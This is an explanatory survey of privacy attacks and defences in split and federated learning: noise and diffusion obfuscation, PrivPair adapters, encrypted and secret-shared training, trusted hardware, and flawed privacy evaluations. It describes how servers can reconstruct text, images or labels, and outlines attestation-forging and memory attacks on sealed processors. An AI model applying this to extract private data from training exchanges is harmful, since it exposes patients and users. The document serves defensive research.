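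UnSplit produced bit-identical results at every setting of $k$ and the penalty, and its images were uniformly black. This indicates that the attack as published stopped working on projected activations, but it does not measure how much information they still contain.

According to the abstract, the method keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy while sending up to 32 times less data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss ranged from 3.2% to 6.0% of the 87.2% baseline. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 5.0% to 13.7% of the 59.5% baseline, and at 32 times less data the model kept 86 to 88% of its accuracy. The penalty was far more damaging when each client had its own first layers. SplitFed is closer to the favourable case because its clients share averaged layers.

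### Adding noise and cleaning it up

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, and most image generators work this way. Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026), in *DiffusedSplitFed*, use one to disguise activations in a U-shaped split for medical image segmentation, the task of outlining structures such as a tumour in a scan. In the two lighter versions of their system, the client draws a random strength $t$ from 1 to 1,000 for each batch and mixes noise into its activations $z_0$:

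$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. A small network then removes the noise in one pass, and the client sends the cleaned result. The cleaned activations are meant to keep the outlines needed for segmentation but lose other details.

In version 1, the client instead adds the noise to an encoding of the correct outline and mixes the result with the activations, which get no noise of their own. This probably explains why version 1 protects less. The mixing also puts information about the labels into what the client sends, which a U-shaped split is supposed to prevent.

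Shiranthika and Saeedi trained attackers on first-round activations paired with the images that produced them. This gave the attackers more information than a real server would normally have. The table compares reconstruction quality with segmentation quality. Segmentation quality is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 when the predicted region matches the true one exactly. Each entry lists the figures for plain SplitFed, version 1 and version 3 (the lightest), in that order. The IoU figures are for the variants that add noise only in the forward pass.

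| Dataset | SSIM of reconstructions | Segmentation IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.845 → 0.812 → 0.692 | 0.887 → 0.897 → 0.903 |
| Human embryos | 0.762 → 0.615 → 0.537 | 0.887 → 0.849 → 0.898 |
| Fetal ultrasound | 0.754 → 0.690 → 0.682 | 0.878 → 0.887 → 0.886 |

The lightest version gave better segmentation than plain SplitFed on all three datasets, but the reconstructions remained fairly close to the originals. Shiranthika and Saeedi also tested ordinary Gaussian noise at several strengths, and it usually damaged the segmentation much more. That comparison covers only segmentation quality, so it does not show which method leaks less at the same accuracy.

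Testing in the first round probably overstates the defence's protection. The training loss includes the squared difference between the original and cleaned activations, so the small network learns to restore what the noise hid. As it improves, the client sends something closer to the original activations.

The random noise strength creates another weakness, because some passes get hardly any noise. With the published settings, 1% of passes have a strength of 10 or less, which makes the noise at most about 4% as large as the activations' normal scale. Over 10 rounds of 12 local passes, about 70% of records would go through at least one such pass, and a server that stores everything could pick that pass out. Shiranthika and Saeedi claim no formal guarantee and say they have not tested attackers who adapt to the diffusion model.

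### PrivPair: disguising text and undoing the disguise

Noise strong enough to protect text also ruins the model, so Jin and colleagues designed PrivPair, which disguises what the client sends in a way that only the client can undo after the server has finished. In a U-shaped split with head $f_A$, middle layers $f_B$ and tail $f_C$, the client adds two adapters, small networks that it never shares.

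1. The client computes its activations $s_A = f_A(x)$ and passes them through the obfuscation adapter $W_1$, which adds a learned disturbance: $s'_A = s_A + h_1(s_A)$.
2. It sends $s'_A$ to the server, which returns $s'_B = f_B(s'_A)$.
3. The recovery adapter $W_2$ repairs the result. It receives $s'_B$ together with the disturbance $\delta_A = s'_A - s_A$, which only the client knows, and computes $\hat{s}_B = s'_B + h_2(s'_B, \delta_A)$.
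4. The client runs the tail on $\hat{s}_B$ and computes the loss against its private labels.
5. In the backward pass, both parties treat the adapters as if they were not there, so the ordinary gradients train the head and the tail.

The client trains the adapters beforehand on public text, with the language model frozen. Let $s_B$ be the output the server would have returned without the disguise. Let $z$, $z'$ and $\hat{z}$ be the tail's predictions from $s_B$, from $s'_B$ and from $\hat{s}_B$. The adapters minimise

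$$L_{W_1} = \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CKA}(s'_B, s_B) - \lambda_2\, \mathrm{JSD}(z', z) + \lambda_3 L_{W_2},$$
$$L_{W_2} = \lambda_4\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat{z} \,\Vert\, z) + \lambda_5 \lVert \hat{s}_B - s_B \rVert^2.$$

CKA measures how similar two sets of activations are in overall geometry, while JSD and KL measure how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The obfuscation adapter therefore learns to make the server's output, and any predictions from it, look wrong. The last term of $L_{W_1}$ stops the obfuscation adapter from learning a disturbance that the recovery adapter cannot repair. The client periodically retrains both adapters for a short time, because the head and tail change during fine-tuning.

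The server's layers stay frozen because Jin and colleagues want the server to end up with a complete model that runs without the adapters. If the layers learned from disguised activations, they would work badly once the adapters were removed.

Their server is honest-but-curious and, after every local step, has all the client's current weights except the adapters. They ran four attacks. "Direct forward" applies the tail to the server's output and reads off the predicted tokens. TAG and LAMP search for text that reproduces the observed gradients, and BiSR also decodes the activations. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on MentalChat16K, a set of mental health conversations, and the accuracy of the same model after fine-tuning on Banking77. The model scored 54.3% on Banking77 before fine-tuning.

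| | Direct forward | TAG | LAMP | BiSR | Accuracy on Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 70.9% |
| Noise on activations | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 52.5% |
| NoPeek | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.0% |
| PrivPair | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 66.4% |

Noise made the fine-tuned model worse than the original and hardly affected the strongest attacks. Across all four models and three datasets, PrivPair kept the first three attacks' scores at 0.05 or below. The BiSR attack scored 0.95 to 1.00 without a defence and 0.00 to 0.27 with PrivPair. The change in classification accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 4.5. Results were similar in a federated test with 64 clients. On a small device with 8 gigabytes of memory, the client's part of a 3-billion-weight model used 2,655 megabytes, and the adapters added another 144. Total training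 time rose by about 40%, mostly because of the initial adapter training.

Jin and colleagues report that BiSR was the hardest attack to suppress, but they don't give a reason. A possible reason is that neither privacy term in the adapter's training loss penalises a disturbed activation $s'_A$ that someone can still decode directly, and BiSR starts by decoding $s'_A$. Both terms apply to the output of the server's layers, $s'_B$, and the predictions from it. The adapter also adds its disturbance to the original activation rather than replacing it, and Jin and colleagues say that they did not intend to hide the original activation's structure fully.

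They also did not retrain BiSR's decoder on disguised activations. They argue that the attacker would need known texts paired with their disguised versions, and the adapter that makes those never leaves the client. But training the adapters on public text requires the output of $f_B$, which the server holds. If the client trains them through the server, the server receives both the plain and the disguised activations of the same text. It could recover the text from the plain activations with a known attack and pair it with the disguised ones. A client could avoid this by training the adapters on a trusted machine that holds the whole model, if one exists.

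The gradients are also exposed, because the backward pass ignores the adapters and the client sends the server the undisguised gradient at the tail's true input. TAG and LAMP failed to exploit this gradient, probably because they worked from the server's own output, which the disguise had corrupted. An attacker who searched for the tail's input and the labels together would not depend on that output.

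### The defences compared

The accuracy losses below are in percentage points unless noted otherwise. They come from different models and tasks, so they show the size of each trade-off but can't be used to rank the methods. All of these tests assume the server follows the protocol.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Strongest attacker tested | Cost in accuracy | Trust left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
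| Clipped and noised gradients (Thapa and colleagues) | Formal, for the client's weights | None | About 19 on MNIST | The main server still receives activations computed from the original records |
| PixelDP noise layer (Thapa and colleagues) | Formal in outline, for small changes to an image, and weaker with every pass | Gradient matching, by Wang and colleagues | 1 to 38 more on MNIST; 12.5 on CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon' = 0.1$ | The main server must not combine its records of many passes |
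| Noise added once (Deng and colleagues) | Formal, and does not weaken over rounds | Inversion by a party that knows the client's architecture | None reported | Protection depends on a small epsilon, and the client's layers cannot learn |
| NoPeek (tested by Jin and colleagues) | None | BiSR | 4 to 71 on Banking77 | The server can still read most of the text |
| Random masks (Wang and colleagues) | A bound on reconstruction error that can shrink to almost nothing | Gradient matching | 0.4 on CIFAR-100 | The server must not train a decoder on masks it draws itself |
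| Noise and group averaging (Zaland and colleagues) | None calculated | Inversion network trained on similar images | 2 to 2.5% | The parameter server sees each client's activations and weights |
| LightSplit (Cihangiroglu and colleagues) | None | SDAR and FORA, with the projection known | 3 to 6% of the baseline on CIFAR-10, 5 to 14% on CIFAR-100 | The server can learn class averages and some detail of each image |
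| DiffusedSplitFed (Shiranthika and Saeedi) | None | Decoder trained on first-round activations paired with their images | From a gain of 2.4 to a loss of 4.6 in IoU | The server must not exploit later rounds or nearly noise-free passes |
| PrivPair (Jin and colleagues) | None | BiSR, with a decoder trained on undisguised activations | From a gain of 0.9 to a loss of 4.5 | The adapters must stay secret, and the server must not learn from their training |

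## Defences that keep the server from reading what it computes on

Clients that add noise to their activations or compress them still send the server something it can read. Homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and trusted hardware let the server run its layers on activations it cannot read, so reconstruction attacks have nothing to start from. All three add overhead, and the client still has to rely on a key, a second company or a chip manufacturer, respectively.

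### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. When the key holder decrypts the result, it matches what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers.

A toy version shows how. The client picks the secret key 100,003. To encrypt a small number, it adds a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the key:

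$$3 \to 3 + 200 + 5 \times 100{,}003 = 500{,}218, \qquad 4 \to 4 + 100 + 7 \times 100{,}003 = 700{,}125.$$

The server receives only 500,218 and 700,125. It adds them and returns 1,200,343. The client divides this by 100,003, which leaves a remainder of 307, and the last two digits, 07, give the answer, 7. If the server multiplies the two numbers instead, it returns 350,215,127,250. The client's division then leaves a remainder of 21,112, and the last two digits give the correct product, 12.

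The random hundreds are noise, and they grow with every operation. Here they reached 300 after the addition and 21,100 after the multiplication. Multiplying again by 700,125 would push the noise past 100,003, and the client would decrypt a wrong result. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications before someone must refresh the encrypted numbers, either with a slow procedure called bootstrapping or by sending them to the key holder.

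Most work on encrypted split training uses the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of decimal numbers into one encrypted message and gives approximate results. The server can only add and multiply encrypted data, so it has to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomial approximations.

### An encrypted training step

In *Split Ways*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) applied CKKS to a small U-shaped network that sorts single heartbeats into five types. The client runs two convolutional layers and the softmax. The server runs one fully connected layer with 256 inputs and five outputs, because encrypted computation is too slow for more.

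1. The client, which created the keys and kept the secret one, runs a batch of four heartbeats through its layers. It encrypts the activations $A$ and sends them.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted activations by its unencrypted weights $W$, adds the biases and returns the encrypted outputs.
3. The client decrypts the outputs, applies the softmax and computes the loss against its private labels.
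4. The client sends two gradients that the server can read: $G$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the gradient with respect to $W$.
5. The server updates its weights and returns the cut-layer gradient, also unencrypted.

In step 4, the server learns most of what the encryption protects. The client's tail contains only a softmax, so each row of $G$ is proportional to $p - y$ and reveals the type of heartbeat. The server can also solve for the activations $A$, because it knows $G$ and the gradient with respect to $W$, which equals $G^{\top}A$. Khan and colleagues acknowledged the activation leak but accepted it so that the server could keep its weights unencrypted, which prevented noise from building up in them.

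Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) carried out this attack in *Split Without a Leak*. Their server set the client's batch size to five, with one record per class, so that $G$ would be a square matrix it could invert. The recovered activations looked very similar to the real ones, and parts of them resembled the original heartbeats. A batch of four should be even easier to attack. The entries in each row of $G$ add up to zero, so only four of the five equations for each activation value are independent. Four equations are too few to recover five records but enough to recover four, the batch size in the original experiments.

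To fix this, Nguyen and colleagues had the client send only $G$. The server computes the weight gradient from the encrypted activations, so its weights become encrypted too. To clear the accumulated noise, the server adds a mask to the encrypted weights and sends them to the client, which decrypts them and sends them back. The server then removes the mask.

This appears to restore the leak. The server now has its new weights in readable form, so it can subtract the old ones and divide by the learning rate to get the weight gradient that the remedy was meant to hide. The published algorithm transfers the weights this way after every batch, so the same equations apply. The labels also remain exposed, because $G$ is still sent unencrypted.

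*A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) proves that someone who intercepts or alters the messages learns nothing from them except when the parties sent them. The proof does not cover attacks by the server, which can read the gradients because the client encrypts them with the server's public key.

*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) avoids sending the server unencrypted gradients. It encrypts the server's weights with the client's key and reverses the usual split, so the server runs the first layers and the client runs the last ones. The client decrypts the server's output, finishes the forward pass, and encrypts the gradient before returning it. The system was up to 210 times faster than earlier encrypted methods. In the mode that needs less computation, the server holds the records unencrypted and only the labels are secret. This suits a client who wants to outsource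 storage, but it gives up the main purpose of split learning. The client can also encrypt the records, which takes more computation.

All of these protocols have a single client. Extending *CURE* or Nguyen and colleagues' protocol to many clients is hard because the server's weights are encrypted with one client's key. A second client could continue the training only if it had the same key, and any client with that key could decrypt what the others sent.

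### What encryption costs

The table shows the cost of one pass over 13,245 heartbeats. The two rows for Khan and colleagues use different encryption settings.

| | Time | Data sent | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on one machine, unencrypted | 4.8 seconds | None | 88.06% |
| U-shaped split, unencrypted | 8.6 seconds | 33 megabytes | 88.06% |
| Khan and colleagues, smaller setting | 4.2 hours | 4.49 terabytes | 85.41% |
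| Khan and colleagues, larger setting | 14 hours | 37.84 terabytes | 85.31% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2.3 hours | 240 gigabytes | 83.49% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe their protocol as about 6 times faster than *Split Ways*, with almost 160 times less traffic, but that comparison uses the larger *Split Ways* setting. Compared with the smaller setting, which was also slightly more accurate, their protocol is 1.8 times faster and sends 19 times less data.

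Khan and colleagues ran both parties on one computer, so their timings exclude data transfer. Sending 4.49 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would add about ten hours to each pass. The same computer could train the whole 2,061-weight neural network in under five seconds per pass, so a client with that hardware gains nothing from the server. *CURE* makes larger networks possible, but *TL++* (2026) describes *CURE*'s overhead as still substantial for deep networks that need many training steps.

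Encryption adds much less overhead when the server only has to average. Yüksel (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, used CKKS in federated learning on heart recordings from 18,869 patients, divided among simulated hospitals. Encryption added 30% overhead to training when the hospitals held different patients, and 456% when they held different parts of the data about the same patients. The overhead was highest, at 1,200%, when the data were divided in both ways and one participant held the outcome labels and also did the aggregation.

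Yüksel's study is a better guide to the overhead of protecting model updates from SplitFed's aggregation server, which, like the server in the study, only needs to average them. The study did not involve split training, where the overhead in the table above is more than a thousandfold. Its accuracies, from 97.1% to 99.9%, are hard to interpret because one encrypted arrangement beat the model trained on pooled data, which reached 98.5%.

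With homomorphic encryption, the client relies on its own key management and encryption software, rather than on the server, to keep its data private. It must still trust the server to compute correctly, because a decrypted result doesn't prove how the server produced it. Kanpak and colleagues therefore assume an honest-but-curious server, and say that protecting against a malicious one would need computationally heavy additions such as zero-knowledge proofs.

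The server can also count and time the messages. If each encrypted message holds 4,096 numbers and a client sends GPT-2 activations, which have 768 numbers per token, a five-token text fits in one message and a 32-token text needs six. The server therefore learns roughly how long each text is unless the client pads all texts to the same length.

### Splitting numbers between two servers

Secret sharing needs no key. The client splits each number into two random-looking parts and gives one to each of two servers. In arithmetic modulo 100, it could split 7 into 58 and 49. Either part alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99.

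To add the two hidden numbers, each server adds its own parts. The first gets 58 + 91 = 149, or 49 modulo 100, and the second gets 49 + 14 = 63. The two results add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100, which is the correct sum.

Multiplication takes some preparation. Before the calculation, someone gives the servers parts of three other numbers, such as $a = 3$, $b = 8$ and their product $c = 24$. To multiply $x = 7$ by $y = 5$, the servers jointly reveal $x - a = 4$ and $y - b = -3$, which say nothing about $x$ and $y$ because $a$ and $b$ are random. They then use

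$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b) = 24 + 32 - 9 - 12 = 35.$$

Each server computes its share of the answer from its shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$. These prepared numbers are called a Beaver triple, and every multiplication uses a new one. *TL++* notes that the shares do not expand during linear operations the way encrypted numbers do, and that the overhead of those operations depends on the size of the activations rather than the depth of the model.

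Functions such as ReLU need a comparison with zero, which is awkward to build from additions and multiplications. Function secret sharing handles it by splitting the function instead of the number. Suppose activations are whole numbers modulo 10, with 5 to 9 standing for −5 to −1. The client's activation is 2. It adds a random mask of 4 and sends both servers the result, 6. Each server also holds a table:

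| Masked value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Server 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Both servers look up entry 6 in their tables, where one finds 9 and the other finds 3. These add up to 12, or 2 modulo 10, which is the ReLU of 2. Neither server can work out the mask from its own table, because each table alone looks random. Real systems use short keys that generate the entries on demand, since a full table for 32-bit numbers would have over four billion entries.

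### Split Happens

*Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) combines these techniques in a U-shaped split with one client and two servers. The client masks its activations and sends the same masked values to both servers. The servers run the middle layers together, using Beaver triples for the fully connected layers and function secret sharing for ReLU, and each returns a share of the output. The client adds the shares, runs the last layer, computes the loss against its own labels and starts the backward pass, which also uses shares. *Make Split, not Hijack* had already combined function secret sharing with a basic split, but its servers could see the labels and the model's output.

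The protocol is meant to block label inference, reconstruction attacks such as PCAT and FORA, and feature-space hijacking, for which Khan and colleagues rely on the proof in *Make Split, not Hijack*. These attacks need activations or gradients that the server can read, and an honest-but-curious server in this protocol has neither. The published proof for label inference is loose, because it compares the sizes of masked and unmasked numbers and requires the mask to be large. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that if the client picks each mask uniformly at random and uses it once, every possible activation is equally consistent with what a server sees. Reusing a mask would break this, because subtracting the two masked messages would reveal the difference between the activations.

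The table compares ten passes of training with and without the protection. The smaller network has four layers and the larger one has five.

| Network and data | Time, plain U-shaped split | Time, Split Happens | Traffic, plain | Traffic, Split Happens | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Split Happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | 1.4 min | 171 min | 692 MB | 1,434 MB | 99.3% | 97.2% |
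| Smaller, Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 min | 362 min | 694 MB | 2,660 MB | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| Smaller, CIFAR | 1.2 min | 570 min | 578 MB | 2,217 MB | 65.8% | 45.8% |
| Larger, MNIST | 1.2 min | 514 min | 1,039 MB | 4,041 MB | 99.2% | 92.0% |
| Larger, CIFAR | 1.0 min | 996 min | 866 MB | 3,367 MB | 63.7% | 44.1% |

Traffic grows two- to fourfold, far less than under homomorphic encryption. The servers can also run several layers. Training still takes between 119 and about 1,000 times as long. These times come from one desktop computer, and two servers in different data centres would also have to wait for each other's messages.

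The 20-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR is too large for most uses, but secret sharing may not be the cause. Khan and colleagues also ran AriaNN, an older system that puts the entire network under function secret sharing. It reached 65.6% on the smaller network, almost the same as unprotected training, but took 2,234 minutes, about four times as long as Split Happens. The loss more likely comes from something in the way the split versions train, which would make it fixable.

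The activation stays hidden only if the two servers do not share their tables. If they add the tables together, the entries are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0. These start to rise after entry 4, so the mask must be 4 and the activation must be 6 − 4 = 2. The client would not notice. Khan and colleagues assume that independent hosts run the servers, so the client has to judge whether two companies are independent in practice, which they may not be if they rent machines from the same cloud provider.

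Whoever prepares the Beaver triples and the function keys knows the masks, so that job has to stay with the client or go to a third party that will not help either server. A dishonest server can also alter the results without learning anything. If it adds 10 to its part of a gradient, the client's total changes by 10, and the client cannot detect the change from the sum. Both servers still see the number, size and timing of the messages and know the shape of the layers they run.

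### Sealed processors

Trusted hardware lets the server's machine work on readable data inside a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area's memory and blocks every other program on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing it.

Before it sends anything, the client uses a procedure called remote attestation to check which program the server's processor has loaded. The client has already inspected the program it expects and computed its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the program. The processor computes the fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded and signs it with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. If the operator has added a line that copies activations to a disk, the fingerprints will not match and the client will refuse to connect.

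In split training, a main server could run its layers inside such a sealed area. This would need no polynomial substitutes for ReLU and no second company, and the cut-layer gradients could travel back encrypted. No published split-learning system appears to work this way. One reason may be that a client who trusts the sealed area could send its raw records there, and so has little privacy reason to split the network.

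Google's new federated learning system keeps the server from reading the training data it processes. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now uses it to train language models for its Android keyboard. A phone encrypts its training data and uploads it with an access policy that lists the only programs allowed to process it. A key service, which like those programs runs in sealed processors, releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches the policy. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log, which outside auditors can also read, contains both the policy and the key service's software. The programs add noise for differential privacy before they release a model.

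Raw data leaves the phone in this system, contrary to the original idea of federated learning. But the phones do much less work, and outsiders can check what the server does with the data. For a Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, while the old system had trained on 8.5 million devices over 38 days.

An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and did equally well in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. Its privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. The standard conversion at $\delta = 0.00001$ gives epsilons of about 3.4 and 6.1. The models trained so far have at most 10 million weights, and Daly and colleagues say that much larger ones may need graphics processors in the sealed machines.

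The company that operates the machines can still see which uploads go into each round of training, but not what they contain. Daly and colleagues also warn that side channels, such as the timing of a computation, may reveal something about the data.

### Attacks on the chips

A client that relies on trusted hardware trusts the manufacturer to have built it correctly, and researchers keep finding flaws. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke the attestation of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP protection. Each chip holds a secret seed from which it derives the key that signs its reports. AMD designed this derivation to prevent a chip running old, vulnerable firmware from producing the signature of a newer version.

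Shen and Qin got around this using only software. They used a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then extracted the seed by exploiting its storage, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version.

The attack requires full control of the machine and the ability to replace its firmware. An operator has both, and an intruder might gain them. Google's system also uses SEV-SNP, and its policies set minimum firmware versions, but a forged report can list any version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan chips, so a careful client could refuse reports from that generation.

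*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a memory module and its slot. Current sealed processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same values. TEE.fail records those values and uses the repetitions to extract secrets. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location. A full repair requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

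*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist such attacks better because the attacker needs physical access to the machine. This protects clients from outsiders but not from the company that owns the data centre, which in split training may be the party the client wanted to guard against.

### The trained model

Anyone who can query the finished network can attempt membership inference, no matter how well the servers protected the activations. In *Split Ways*, the server can also read its own layers once training ends, whereas in *CURE* it cannot use its layers without the client's key.

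Differential privacy limits what the model itself reveals. When the computation is hidden from the server, the protected program can add noise to a sum over many records, as Google's does, instead of the client adding noise to each activation separately. The model then loses much less accuracy for the same epsilon.

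## How privacy claims for split training are tested, and how the tests fail

Encryption and secret sharing come with proofs, but researchers judge most other defences for split training by attacking them. They run a few attacks, measure what the attacks recover, and call the system private if the figure is low, although a flawed test can also produce a low figure.

### Why a failed attack proves little

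An attack that rebuilds a patient's record from a client's messages shows that the messages contained the record, but if it fails, a better attack might still recover it. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on leakage, and trying more attacks can raise that bound but not lower it.

Real attacks often do worse when they use more of the exchanged messages, even though an attacker could in principle ignore the extra ones. *SoK* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026), a review whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", reports its own experiment with a small U-shaped network trained to recognise twelve activities from motion sensors, with the labels kept on the client. A simple classifier that saw the cut-layer gradients identified the right activity 91.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing and 40.5% for the trained network itself. When the classifier also saw the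 activations, its accuracy fell to 81.5%. The activations cannot have made the labels safer, so the lower score reflects a weaker attack.

Successful attacks also need checking. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reports that the usual way of scoring attacks that rebuild training images from a finished model counts false positives as successes, so it overstates how well the attacks work. Even a real success proves a leak only in the setting tested. For example, gradient matching works on small networks, but *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* found that it is unlikely to work on modern ones.

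### Untested channels and weak attackers

The U-shaped system with decoys passed its privacy check because the check covered the activations but not the returned gradient. After finding this gap, Politis and Pappas listed nine kinds of evidence the cloud could use. They had measured only the activations, the gradients and the two combined, leaving six unmeasured, including timing and the history of messages across training steps.

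Encryption can leave the same kind of gap. In another experiment by Alkharsh and colleagues, a device encrypted its sensor readings $x$ and the wearer's heart rate $y$, and a server trained a linear model on them. To let the server continue, the key holder decrypted the model's error on each record and sent it back:

$$e = w \cdot x + b - y.$$

Training started with $w$ and $b$ at zero, so the first error was $-y$. The server could read every heart rate in the first round without breaking the encryption.

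A test with a weak attacker is harder to recognize as flawed, because it covers the right channel and still finds little. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard search for the input text of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights stalled at the deeper layers. The paper's own attack recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens almost completely from the middle layer, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Someone who had run only the standard search would have concluded that a deep cut protects the text.

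Some defences stop an attack by disrupting its search, and a small change to the search gets round them. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defences for face-recognition networks. They replaced the standard attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. On one face dataset, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increase was for a defence that suppresses the gradients the standard attack follows. Against this defence, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

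The choice of attack also matters in the dispute over whether split training of language models is safe. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) used a search similar to Yao and Li's, but fixed the client's weights at their known values instead of searching for them too. On ten language models, the search recovered at least 92% of the tokens on average, and it still worked when the client added noise or dropped part of each activation. Their texts were much shorter than Yao and Li's, and the models were answering prompts rather than training.

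### Probes and scores that miss leaks

A probe that finds no leak may be too weak to detect one. To test their probes, Politis and Pappas planted leaks of known size. With a leak in 4% of the data, their main probe beat guessing by only 0.35 percentage points, well within the one-point limit for passing. It first exceeded the limit when the leak reached 6%, so a pass could not rule out a smaller leak.

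A probe can also work on one system and fail on another. A small transformer trained as a probe recovered over 28% of tokens from undefended activations at one cut, where guessing would get about 4%. It did barely better than guessing on undefended activations from a different setup, so a low score on a defended version of that setup would not have shown that the defense worked.

The same paper examines three outside evaluations of split language models, including Chen and colleagues' study of BiSR. None of them combined a planted leak, a control with shuffled labels and a pass mark fixed in advance. Politis and Pappas chose the three deliberately, so the finding doesn't show how common the omission is.

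A privacy test that measures the wrong thing can make a defence look safe even when an attack works. Secret mixup almost stopped exact recovery of whole passages, but the attacker still recovered most of the tokens. Averages can also hide the exposure of a single person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a membership test of this defence on $|D|$ people, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies can exceed the share of non-members it wrongly flags by at most $1/|D|$. With 50,000 people that is 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes while fully exposing one person. Aerni and colleagues recommend planting records that resemble the most vulnerable ones,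 called canaries, and measuring leakage on those alone.

For images, the measured quality of a reconstruction depends heavily on who or what judges it. When Smith and colleagues scored one set of reconstructed faces with two classifiers, one recognised the right person in 43.0% of them and the other in 90.1%. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in a different review with the same short title, *SoK*, found that researchers had not agreed on a formal definition of a reconstruction attack or on a way to measure its quality.

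### Leaks that build up over rounds

Many tests use only a single snapshot. Shiranthika and Saeedi, for example, attacked only first-round activations. A real server can store everything it receives over the whole of training. In the heart-rate experiment, the server knows its own $w$ and $b$, and it knows $y$ after the first round, so each error it receives gives it one linear equation in the twelve sensor readings.

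Alkharsh and colleagues measured the error of the reconstructed readings on a scale where filling in zeros scores 1. The error was 1.000 with one round and 0.082 with five, but it jumped to 34.7 with ten. The model changes little from round to round, so the later equations nearly repeat the earlier ones, and solving them magnifies rounding errors. Ridge regularisation, the standard remedy, penalises very large solutions and reduced the ten-round error to 0.061. Without it, a tester might have concluded that more rounds made the readings safer.

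This attack has limits. When training started from nonzero values, the error stayed near 0.88 with five rounds, and also with ten rounds even after regularisation. The server must also know which errors belong to the same record, and reconstruction failed badly when a quarter of the records were mismatched. Combining rounds also helped against the U-shaped network. With one more layer on the client, the gradients from round ten alone revealed 94.4% of the activities, while those from rounds one, five and ten together revealed 99.1%.

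### Sorting broken tests from broken defences

In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (November 2026), Politis and Pappas re-examined four of their own test campaigns and two related security claims. They gave each claim one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A probe that passed its checks exceeded the limit fixed in advance | Gradient probes in 13 of 19 configurations |
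| Non-detection | A working attack stayed within the limit | A wiretapper recovered 3.7% of tokens from activations rotated with a secret key |
| Undetermined | The necessary probes were missing or failed their checks | The other 6 of the 19 configurations |
| Invalid | A mistake meant that the score measured something else | Activations matched with the wrong tokens |
| Out of scope | The claim covers a stronger attacker than the test did | Applying the wiretapper's result to a server that holds the key |

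The invalid result came from an off-by-one error. The code checked the probe's answer for each token against the token after it. In "The patient denies chest pain", a probe given the activation for "patient" would have scored a point for answering "denies". The scores measured how well the probe predicted the next token, not whether a server could read the current one. The campaign had taken them as evidence that the text was hard to reconstruct.

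The 19 configurations came from a search for a defence that protected the text, kept the model accurate and still benefited from the server's layers. The rules required 24 probes, covering three targets, four channels and two families of defence. Only four probes passed their checks, and all four were attempts to recover input bytes from gradients. Those four established breaches in 13 configurations. The other six configurations damaged the model too much, gained too little from the server, or both. None of the 19 survived, and repairing the other 20 probes could only have added breaches.

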